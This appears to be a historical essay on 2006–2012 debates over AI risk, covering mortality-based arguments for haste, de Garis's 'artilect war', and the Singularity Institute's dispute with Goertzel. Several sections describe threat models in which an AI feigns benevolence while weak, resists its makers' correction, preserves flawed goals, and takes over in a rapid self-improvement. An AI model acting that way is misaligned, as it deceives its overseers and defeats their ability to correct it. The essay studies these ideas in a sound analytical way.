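Yudkowsky had argued in 1996 that daily deaths were a reason to build AI sooner. After 2005 this was more often a motive than a worked-out argument. The New Atlantis reported that Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to end ageing, told a panel at the 2009 Summit that he had been horrified to find nobody working on it. He favoured medical research, but AI was an obvious possible shortcut, and MIRI's list of Summit talks includes Ben Goertzel's 2010 talk "AI against aging".

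The argument is that a superintelligence would soon prevent almost all deaths, so delaying it by a year would mean another year of deaths. Around 2009, about 55 million people died each year out of a world population of 6.8 billion, or 0.81 per cent. But a year of safety work might also make the machine less likely to kill everyone. If only people already alive count, and all their lives count equally, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

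The exact threshold also depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if its builders launch it now, *r* the amount by which a year's work would lower that chance, and *m* the share of people who die in a year. If the launch is now, a person survives with probability 1 − *p*. If it is a year away, the person has to survive both the year and the launch, with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *r*). Waiting is better when

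*r* > (1 − *p*) × *m* / (1 − *m*).

When *p* is small, the right-hand side is about 0.8 percentage points. When *p* is one half, it falls to 0.4 points, because half of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

By this calculation, a ten-year delay must lower a small risk by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. By the calculation Bostrom preferred in "Astronomical Waste", which counts everyone who might ever live, a reduction of one in a hundred million is enough. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about eight million, so people could disagree about delay even if they agreed about computers.

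Several assumptions push the 0.8 figure up. One is that AI would immediately stop all deaths. If it stopped only half, the threshold would roughly halve. Another is that every death is an equal loss. Most people who die in a given year are old, and if AI gave everyone centuries of healthy life, they would lose as much by dying as the young. If it only cured particular diseases, they would lose far fewer years, and delay would do less harm. A risk of war or plague during the delay would raise the threshold. Above all, the calculation gives only the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay, and nobody in 2009 could say how much a year's delay would actually reduce the risk.

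In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) redoes the calculation for people now alive and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models allow for progress in safety, a better quality of life after success, and extra years of life being worth less as they accumulate. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of the models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

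A simple example shows how the acceptable risk can be so high. Suppose a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,000 with it. Launching it raises that person's life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below 96 per cent. But this compares launching with never launching. Waiting one year would take very little from that person, so someone who accepts a large risk in principle can still recommend a delay for a modest gain in safety.

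In a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that he had left out the impersonal view, on which reducing existential risk comes first. One commenter expected people to quote the paper's narrow calculation as vague support for acceleration anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people might be one part of a more plausible mixed ethics, and so was worth studying separately. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström classed the paper as accelerationism, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58, and wrote that he wanted to reach 65 without dying in an AI catastrophe. Although he is one of the existing people the calculation is about, he evidently would not accept the risk.

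Economists have reached very different answers about how much risk to accept from AI, depending on how they value extra wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must decide whether to build a transformative AI that might cause immediate extinction but would otherwise greatly speed up economic growth. If each doubling of consumption adds as much to welfare as the last, the planner accepts a considerable risk. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, the planner accepts almost none, because people who already live well would gain little from more wealth and could lose their lives. Much of the case for haste therefore depends on longer life, since greater wealth alone may not justify the risk.

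In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much money, rather than time, people should give up for safety. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's output per person. Concern for living people is therefore not only a reason against delay but also a reason to spend very heavily on safety in the meantime, though the figure does not settle whether to wait.

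### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom and the young Yudkowsky had both argued that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology, so that it could help people survive nanotechnology when it came. In a comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute argued that a disaster with existing technology could throw civilisation back to the Middle Ages, but the survivors could rebuild. He thought nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology were more serious because they might let a small group cause human extinction. He also thought nanotechnology was much easier to foresee than AI, because it was the last stage of a long history of precision machining and most of the remaining work was engineering.

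The case for speed also requires that people could not control such tools by themselves and that a superintelligence could. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, defended a modest version of the second claim in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He wrote that AI, unlike nanotechnology or biotechnology, helps people analyse all the other technologies. When people began building machines that used a lot of energy, hardly anyone suspected that these might warm the climate, and the next danger might develop much faster. McGinnis thought AI could act as a "fire alarm" for such dangers, estimate the risks from earthquakes and asteroids, and calm unfounded fears that hold back useful inventions.

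An AI that warns of danger does not have to be a superintelligence, though. McGinnis himself said that AI would be useful for this purpose even if it never surpassed humans, so a cautious person could support building it and still want to delay anything more powerful. Stopping a swarm of self-replicating machines, by contrast, might require a superintelligence, but somebody would have to make that superintelligence safe first.

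Whether to hurry then depends on how much extinction risk other technologies pose each year and how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose the other technologies together carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove it. For someone who cares only about extinction, another year of safety work is worth the wait if it lowers the extinction risk from AI by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody had a good estimate of either number. Faster computers would also not necessarily bring AI before the other dangerous technologies. Bill Joy had warned that they would make it easier to design dangerous organisms and nanomachines too, so a general acceleration might bring all of these technologies sooner without changing their order.

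### Thiel's fear that it would take too long

Others worried that progress might stop. Vernor Vinge considered the possibility in his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, though he still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. Peter Thiel spoke about a stalled Singularity in "Macroeconomics and Singularity", a talk at the Singularity Summit on 4 October 2009.

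Thiel began by asking the audience which of seven threats worried them most. According to The New Atlantis's live blog and Notaro, who was also in the hall, the threats were killer robots, runaway biotechnology, runaway nanotechnology, war in the Middle East with new weapons, a totalitarian state, global warming, and a Singularity that takes too long to happen. The New Atlantis's blogger estimated that about 10 per cent raised their hands for the robots and 30 per cent for the slow Singularity, amid laughter and applause. Notaro wrote that he had raised his hand for the slow Singularity in all seriousness. According to the blogger's paraphrase, Thiel then said that the slow Singularity was perhaps the most dangerous of the seven, although people rarely talked about it.

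Thiel argued that all credit is a claim on the future, and that a society can pay its debts only if it grows as much as it expected to. A credit crisis, in his view, means that people were wrong about growth, so he saw the crash of 2008 as a technology crisis and considered housing and banking secondary. He said that Americans had expected decades earlier to be rich and bored by 2009, but their real wages had not risen since 1973 and they worked longer hours. Khan, who found the talk pessimistic overall, reports in *Singularity Summit 2009* that Thiel told the audience to compare the world around them with the science fiction of the 1950s. Thiel expected political trouble if growth did not return, and according to Notaro, he said that capitalism in crisis turns into totalitarianism. He concluded that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

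The blogger from The New Atlantis asked Thiel what happens when growth reaches its limits. Thiel conceded that there might be another collapse like the last one, and said that people would have to deal with it then. The blogger objected that needing growth does not make it possible, and compared the argument to claiming a poker pot with a pair of threes because one has already spent the winnings. A reader of the blog also disputed Thiel's facts. The reader said that employers' spending on health care and other benefits had risen a great deal since 1973, even if wages had not, and that annual working hours had fallen from 1,888 to 1,792.

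Thiel's diagnosis also conflicts with Kurzweil's. On the same day in the same hall, Kurzweil showed updated charts of accelerating progress which, if correct, meant there was little danger of a slow Singularity. Thiel's view implied that the law of accelerating returns had failed in most of the economy for 35 years. The audience applauded both men, although they favoured speed for nearly opposite reasons.

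Thiel showed some concern for safety. Myers reported that he had given more than $100,000 to the Singularity Institute, and the word "Good" is important to his conclusion. But much of what he asked for was ordinary productivity growth, which better energy, transport or medicine could supply without a superintelligence. His investments may also have shaped his emphasis. According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he said at the 2007 Summit that the only bet worth making was on a wildly successful Singularity, because correctly predicting the end of the world would not make an investor much money. This is good investment advice, but it gives no reason to think that success is likely.

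### Restraint would hand the lead to worse actors

McGinnis also argued against Joy's call for relinquishment. Computing power had become central to military strength. The United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. If it alone gave up research into strong AI, he argued, hostile states would have more incentive to develop it. McGinnis thought an international agreement would fail, because Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it was to stop determined governments from pursuing even nuclear weapons, which need large plants and rare materials. AI research needed neither, and people could pursue it by many different routes, even "in a garage".

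Joy had also suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous work. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, that governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, and that industry would pay them well to break it. He added that even a scientist who meant to keep it could not predict which discoveries would lead to strong AI.

But McGinnis did not want an unregulated race. He proposed that the US government fund friendly AI through panels of expert reviewers, as it funds medical research, starting with a small programme and expanding it if it worked. He thought friendly AI could help protect people from less friendly kinds if it kept a head start. He noted that the Singularity Institute also considered relinquishment infeasible, but that it seemed to want the government to stay out altogether.

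He was much more confident than the Institute that researchers could make AI friendly. He argued that evolution had given humans a desire for power, and that a machine that did not evolve need not have one. He admitted that competition between programs might breed such a desire, or that it might emerge unexpectedly. But he thought the more common danger would be indifference to human welfare, which he called "much more easily cured" because programmers could tell a machine to give weight to human values. Yudkowsky regarded getting a machine to do this as the unsolved problem, and his objection to Hibbard's happiness detector applied even if the machine had no desire for power.

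McGinnis's point about verification was more convincing, but it assumed that strong AI would be cheap to build. If it needed enormous computers, inspectors would have something to look for. He was also confident that the United States would be the safest leader, but other governments can make the same argument about themselves. If Washington and Beijing each conclude that the other must not build strong AI first, both will speed up and have less time for the safety research that McGinnis wanted.

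### Worthy successors and the artilect war

People who accepted the first four arguments saw human survival as part of the goal, but Hans Moravec, in his argument with Joy in 2000, did not. Aaronson took a milder view in 2008, writing that if machines demanded their rights "with originality, humor, and wit", people would have to grant them, and that if the machines then quickly made humans obsolete, he would salute them. He was not asking anyone to hurry, but someone who thinks that intelligence and wit matter more than being human has less reason to fear being replaced, and may see delay as keeping better minds out of existence.

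Aaronson's argument is weak where it infers worth from intelligence. The machines he imagined had a sense of humour, but Yudkowsky's smile-making superintelligence would be far cleverer than any human and leave behind nothing that Aaronson would want to salute.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who directed a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, thought that disagreement about humanity's successors would lead to the worst war in history. He presented this prediction at the AGI-08 conference. *The Artilect War* begins with hardware. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and if every connection signals at 10 bits per second, the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second. Extrapolating Moore's law, de Garis expected devices that store one bit on each atom by about 2020. A handheld one could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion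 times as many as a brain, and an asteroid-sized one could process 10⁵². He called machines this powerful artilects, though he acknowledged that raw speed is not intelligence. The best supercomputers of 2008 were close to his figure for the brain but nowhere near human intelligence. He expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge.

De Garis predicted that humanity would divide into three camps over whether to build artilects:

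- **Cosmists** want to build them. Human concerns seem petty to them beside a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and creating godlike minds gives them a kind of scientific religion. They also think that nobody could stop the work, because curiosity is part of human nature, the artificial brain industry will become the world's largest, and neither the United States nor China can afford to fall behind in robot soldiers.
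- **Terrans**, named after the Earth, want to prevent artilects from ever existing. An artilect might come to see humans as pests and exterminate them. Its builders will probably use evolutionary methods that make its behaviour impossible to predict. Terrans also consider Cosmists selfish, since they gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope to avoid the conflict this way, by taking everybody along. De Garis expected them to make it worse, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and would be horrified to watch their own children become alien to them.

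Some of the Cosmists' arguments are reasons to want artilects, but their points about curiosity, business and military rivalry are only reasons to expect them. A Terran could accept all three points and feel more desperate as a result.

De Garis thought desperation would start the war. As household robots grew cleverer each year, political parties would form around the three positions. Then people would assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn down factories. Terrans would know they had to act before the first artilects existed, because afterwards they could not win. They would seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, reasoning that a few million deaths were better than the end of the species. The Cosmists would have expected this and armed themselves. De Garis predicted billions of deaths, and coined the word "gigadeath" for it. He extrapolated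 that number from the death tolls of earlier wars: one million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are a weak basis for a trend, and the long peace between the great powers after 1945 does not fit it.

He described himself, like most of his audiences, as "highly ambivalent", awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the prospect of the war. He usually asked those audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the split was normally no wider than 60–40 either way. In practice he was doing a Cosmist's work. His China-Brain Project had 3 million yuan and four years to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved neural network modules. He wrote openly in the paper that technical people like him were creating the problem. He also quoted his own remark on television in 2000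 that he was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but feared for his grandchildren.

At AGI-09 the following year, de Garis debated J. Storrs Hall, the president of the Foresight Institute. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), Hall thought that the rise of AI would create a utopia, while de Garis thought it would lead to a war that killed billions. Hall called his talk "AGI: The Pathway to a Much, Much Better World". The two forecasts were less directly opposed than they look, because de Garis's war is between groups of humans and starts before any artilect has done anything wrong. Proof that AI could bring a utopia would prevent the war only if the Terrans believed it.

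De Garis retired in 2010 to study mathematics and physics, and he repeated his prediction in an interview two years later (Danaylov 2012, *Hugo de Garis on AI*). In August 2012 he broke publicly with the transhumanists in an essay for Humanity+'s magazine. Some listeners at the 2009 Summit had already disliked Yudkowsky for his manner, according to The New Atlantis, but de Garis objected to the whole purpose of the Singularity Institute.

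33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) lists his five arguments. He said humans cannot foresee the motives of a mind trillions of trillions of times more capable than their own, and he called the belief that they could keep it friendly "intellectually contemptible". He also argued that a brain-like machine would be too complex to predict without running it, by which time it would be too late, and that evolutionary methods would make it even less predictable. Cosmic rays might also damage the machine's molecular circuits and change its goals. His last argument was that funding the Institute's work was pointless because Terran politicians would never trust the Institute's assurances and would ban artilects outright.

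33rd Square called the last argument the weakest, since someone would build an artilect whatever the law said. De Garis had made much the same point in 2008, when he listed the commercial and military pressures that would make Cosmism hard to stop. Cosmic rays are not a serious obstacle, because engineers already design computers to detect and correct the errors they cause. His doubts about prediction are harder to dismiss, and many people at the Institute shared them in some form. They concluded that someone had to find a way to build AI whose goals could be understood in advance, but de Garis concluded that this was impossible.

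He also accused the transhumanists, who hoped technology would augment humanity, of thinking too small. He expected it to "drown" humanity. He estimated that a cubic millimetre of sand, with every atom in use, could compute a quintillion times as fast as a human brain. A person who merged with that much computing power would be almost entirely machine, so the Cyborgs' middle way would have the same result as the Cosmists' way.

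## The Singularity Institute's warning and Ben Goertzel's objections, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Institute did not share de Garis's certainty that Friendly AI was impossible. Yudkowsky made its longest case for putting safety first in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that he circulated as a draft in 2006 and that Oxford University Press published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes. Ben Goertzel, whose AGI project the Institute had helped fund, answered in 2010 that the Institute had shown a disaster was possible and then talked as if it were almost certain.

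### Why the Institute put safety first

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that this works because human brains share almost all their machinery, and that an AI need not share any of it. He asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. His example of the usual mistake was the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would. He argued that even an insect clever enough to re-engineer its own tastes would have no reason to make itself like soft skin if it liked exoskeletons. Likewise, an AI that wasn't kind would have no reason to make itself kinder as it grew cleverer.

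Yudkowsky thought the builders of an AI could choose a design they understood, just as a civil engineer who cannot predict how every possible structure will behave can still design a particular bridge and show that it will carry 30 tons. He did not expect anyone to pick a point on this map at random, but he feared that builders would combine algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the whole, and trust that the result would be friendly. He thought people could survive the builders' ignorance as long as the builders were aware of it.

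Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs without error. When the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might be apocryphal, but failures of this type are common in machine learning. In the same way, an AI could learn a goal that matches its makers' wishes in every situation they can test, but departs from them once it has powers they could not test. By then it might be clever enough to stop them from correcting it.

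A superintelligence with such a goal could kill people without being hostile to them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) worried about competition for resources and dismissed the robot rebellion of fiction, in which machines come to resent their low status. They argued that a superintelligence could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that people would probably die if it had a use for that energy that served its goals better than keeping them alive. It might also pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, because it could not achieve its goals if its makers discovered them and destroyed it.

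The Institute's researchers did not think they could avoid this by giving the AI a list of good rules. Human values are very complicated, and people cannot discover all of them by introspection. Values also change, so an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Most random changes to its values, however, would be worse than no change. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested building an AI that would learn what people value by watching them, questioning them or even scanning their brains. Perhaps it could then do what people would ask for if they knew more, thought faster and could consider more moral arguments.

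They expected an AI with good goals to keep those goals while it rewrote itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. An AI that can foresee the effects of its own modifications should likewise refuse to corrupt its goals. This is less reassuring if the AI's goals are slightly wrong, because it would protect those too.

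Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a sudden rise in intelligence compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If each fission causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. Fermi's team built up the layers of graphite and uranium slowly, but once the reactor passed that threshold, the reaction began to grow on its own. Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI might set off further improvements in the same way. He wrote that there is a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 more on average and one that leads to 1.0006.

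The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky about the threshold. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, a single improvement produces a total of about 1,670 before the process stops, while at 1.0006 the process can continue forever. But growth just above the threshold is not necessarily fast. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double, which is less than 20 minutes if a round takes a second, but more than three years if it takes a day. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because transistors work much faster than neurons, though building factories and running experiments would still take time.

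By 2010 the Institute was also writing about diminishing returns, since an AI would presumably find the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought it would probably improve quickly. They doubted that evolution had brought humans near the limits of intelligence, and wrote that humans were possibly the "dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization".

The case for finishing the safety theory first assumes both that good goals are hard to specify and that an AI's abilities will grow too fast to leave much time for fixing mistakes. If its abilities grow slowly, people may have time to notice that its goals are wrong and correct them. Rapid growth is welcome if good goals are easy to specify.

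### What the Institute asked for

Yudkowsky sorted responses to a dangerous technology by how many people would have to cooperate. Halting the technology requires almost everyone's cooperation, which he thought usually impossible. Slowing it down requires a political majority, which takes decades to build and may never form. Speeding up a beneficial technology may require only one well-funded group, and he thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change world politics.

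He also thought the first AI to pass some critical level of intelligence might decide the future for everyone. In that case one group would need to succeed only once, but on its first attempt and before a less careful group finished. A law that made most AI researchers behave responsibly would not be enough, because a single exception could be fatal. Building AIs that refused to grow beyond a fixed level would not help either, unless they were strong enough to stop others from building AIs without that limit.

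The Institute asked for more safety research but did not ask governments to halt or delay AI research. Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected the kind of global restriction that Bill Joy had suggested, because good AI could cure diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war. They thought those benefits, and the advantage AI would give its owners, would also make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They wanted theorists to design AIs whose goals stayed stable when they modified themselves, neuroscientists to study brain emulation as a possible safe route, and others to build models of AI risk. They also listed work on international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the side most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

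Some people hoped to postpone AI until technology had made humans more intelligent. Yudkowsky had considered working on such enhancement himself. He doubted it would come in time, because scanning a brain and upgrading the copy would take more computing power, and probably far better cognitive science, than building an AI. He compared it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought building the 747 would be easier. He would have been pleased if enhanced humans had built a Friendly AI first. But he thought people who wanted this should speed up the enhancement, and that they would struggle to persuade him to slow down.

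Yudkowsky wanted safety research to go as fast as possible, and his strategy depended on a careful group beating the careless ones. Yet he had reason to regret almost anyone else's progress towards AGI. He particularly disliked progress in neural networks, which are opaque, and in evolutionary methods, which produce programs that do what their makers want only most of the time and only under the conditions they tested. He dreaded a world with many mature and powerful AI techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. In his view, a researcher who published a better learning algorithm could therefore make matters worse without coming near to AGI.

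Anyone who accepted all this had to stop building AGI and publishing ideas about how to build it. The Institute never demanded this of the field, but some of its admirers demanded it of Goertzel and others.

### Doubts about a sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden takeoff in a debate with him on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished the exchange as a book. "Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff.

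In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind could do more than a human mind while using less data and computing. A few programmers could teach it, and later it could learn from a large store of electronic data. On this view, a single project might have everything it needed in one place and could get far ahead of the rest of the world before anyone outside noticed.

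Hanson disagreed, citing the history of economic growth. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, and he thought machine intelligence, probably in the form of brain emulations, might do so again. The economy might then double in weeks or months instead of in about fifteen years. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world, he argued, because innovators trade with others and cannot keep their ideas secret for long. He expected AI to improve through many small advances by different groups, each of which would soon benefit from the others' work.

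Yudkowsky later tried to state the question more exactly. In *New report*, which introduced his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he said that the key issue was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *I* be an AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

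d*I*/d*t* = *c* *I*ᵃ

where *c* is a constant and *a* measures the returns. If *a* is 1, each doubling of ability takes as long as the last. If *a* is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth slows down. If *a* is 1.5, each takes only 0.7 times as long, and if the first doubling takes a year, ability goes to infinity after about three years and five months. No real machine could follow that last curve to the end, but it might follow it for long enough to be dangerous. Nobody had data from which to estimate *a* for a machine that could do AI research.

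Even a good estimate of *a* would settle only half of the argument, because the curve might describe one program in one laboratory, as Yudkowsky expected, or the whole world economy, as Hanson did. If it describes a laboratory, delaying that laboratory's launch by a year gives the world another year to learn how to make it safe, which may decide the outcome. If it describes the economy, there is no single launch to delay, and a group that holds back loses its share of the benefits while hardly changing what happens. Delay also matters less in this case because others can watch early systems go wrong and fix them. But growth across the whole economy could still be fast. If the economy doubled every month, parliaments and courts would have little time to react, so someone could accept Hanson's view and still want a slower transition.

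Yudkowsky complained in his chapter that academic AI researchers did not discuss such matters. He thought they had a taboo against talking about human-level machines after fifty years of failed promises, and that they assumed anyone who worked on Friendly AI was boasting of having a program powerful enough to need it.

In 2008 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members were established researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman's interim report that August recorded general scepticism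 about an intelligence explosion and about machines escaping human control. But the panel agreed that researchers should do more to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected behaviour.

People who thought the Institute alarmist could cite the scepticism in the report, which came from some of the best-known researchers in the field. The Institute's supporters could answer that the same researchers had thought the subject worth a meeting and had asked for more work on safety. The panel's doubts deserved some weight, since its members knew well how poorly the AI systems of 2009 worked. But that knowledge was less useful for judging how a machine that could improve itself would behave, and no one on either side had experience with such a machine.

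### Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET also carried on its website. He was on good terms with the Institute, and wrote that its support in 2008 had been instrumental in starting OpenCog. He had been its Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed in that role. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader, and Goertzel gave up the title after the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. In 2010 he was still one of its advisers, and he and Vassar both sat on the board of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired.

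Goertzel wrote the essay because of comments on his blog. When he posted about OpenCog, his AGI project, people influenced by the Institute told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and that they hoped the project would fail. One wrote that anyone who built an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct link with the Institute, but others had said similar things in the comments and by email.

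Goertzel used "Scary Idea" for the claim that progressing towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He agreed with Bostrom that AGI was an existential risk, and rejected only the likelihood the claim gave it. He also said that Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil all knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea either.

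Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the claim anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little respect for them.
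3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion would follow from these premises. He found the claim about random minds plausible but was not convinced, because great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the rest of the universe. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed a great deal over history and existed in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view about how a hard takeoff from an apparently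 friendly AGI would turn out. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify over the coming years and decades by experimenting with early AGIs.

Goertzel's reply about human values is the least convincing. All the changes he mentioned happened in creatures with human brains, which may be why the values stayed recognisable. They are weak evidence of what would happen to similar values in a different kind of mind that could rewrite itself. His point about a gradual path is stronger. If researchers spend years with machines that are clearly intelligent but not yet superhuman, they will have far better evidence about AGI than anyone had in 2010.

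Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and physicists revise their theories, so a proof based on today's physics might not survive. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reached an IQ of 333, and asked whether this was more outlandish than the Scary Idea. In practice, he argued, nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal, because people grasp human values largely through experience and empathy. He suspected that any mind that achieved high intelligence with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals, but it would need an impractical amount of computing power.

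Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Institute had a partial answer. They hoped to prove something about what an AI was *trying* to do, and did not claim that anyone could prove what its actions would lead to. Nobody can prove that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov, but a person who inspects its program can see that it searches for winning moves. Changes in physics and hungry aliens affect the outcome of an AI's efforts much more than its aims, so this more modest proof avoids those two objections. The other two still apply, because the proof needs a precise statement of what the AI should aim for and a mind simple enough to analyse.

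### Learning from early systems

Goertzel wanted to build simple AGIs and study them rather than wait for a theory. He suggested artificial toddlers, scientists' assistants, video game characters and robot servants. Researchers would observe these systems' thinking and ethical behavior, and gradually develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent AGI and other technologies from going wrong. He thought it would make that decision knowing far more than anyone did in 2010.

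Goertzel's plan was closer to the Institute's than either side suggested. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in the same year that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came nearer. Both sides therefore expected useful evidence to arrive late. Goertzel thought there would be time to use it, while the Institute feared there might be too little time between building a machine that provided this evidence and building one that could not be stopped.

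Early systems might also not provide the right evidence. A robot toddler that behaves well shows only that its training works on a weak machine that depends on people. The network in the tank story had also passed every test its makers gave it, and the Institute's researchers thought that a cleverer system might behave well on purpose until it no longer had to. But Goertzel could fairly reply that theory had a similar weakness. Someone who designs a safe AGI without having studied one has to guess which features matter, and may spend years proving things about a kind of machine that nobody will build.

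Goertzel worried most that "nasty humans" might use early AGIs for mass destruction, or hurry to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. This worry fits awkwardly with his proposal to develop AGI as an open-source project. He said that people must think hard about these risks and protect against them, but did not explain how.

Goertzel opposed slowing down, as the Institute's critics usually did. He pointed out that many people die each day and that other dangerous technologies were on their way, which he suspected unaided humans could not cope with. He suggested he might answer the remark about the Holocaust by saying that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". He also thought that the human race would never voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he or Bill Joy did. That does not fit well with his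 own plan, in which humanity might look at the evidence from early AGIs and decide to pause. The Institute's admirers could ask him why humanity could make that choice later but not now.

### The dialogue of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director, discussed the essay with Goertzel in letters between January and March 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with a list of points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed: AGI was likely within the century and would transform the world; it might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it; a good result would take careful effort; and people were unlikely to stop technological progress voluntarily.

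Muehlhauser and Goertzel spent much of their exchange on how to reason. Muehlhauser thought people should approximate the laws of logic, probability and decision theory as closely as they could. Goertzel replied that the mathematical arguments for those laws assume unlimited computing power, and that no theorem establishes how a mind with limited resources should reason. He also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real, which hurt his credibility with readers of LessWrong. One asked whether Goertzel's belief in psychic phenomena was a reason to put less trust in a hard takeoff, which he also thought possible. Another answered that someone who had already known that Goertzel believed in a hard takeoff should now trust the idea slightly less, while someone learning of both beliefs at once should probably trust it very slightly more.

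Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have the goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine was possible and would keep its goal. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal will try to preserve it, because the system would achieve less of that goal if it switched to another. Goertzel's intuition was that the machine could not exist. He expected any real mind to run partly on unconscious processes, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, and he thought such a mind would drift away from goals this stupid. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said the Institute had none for the opposite view either.

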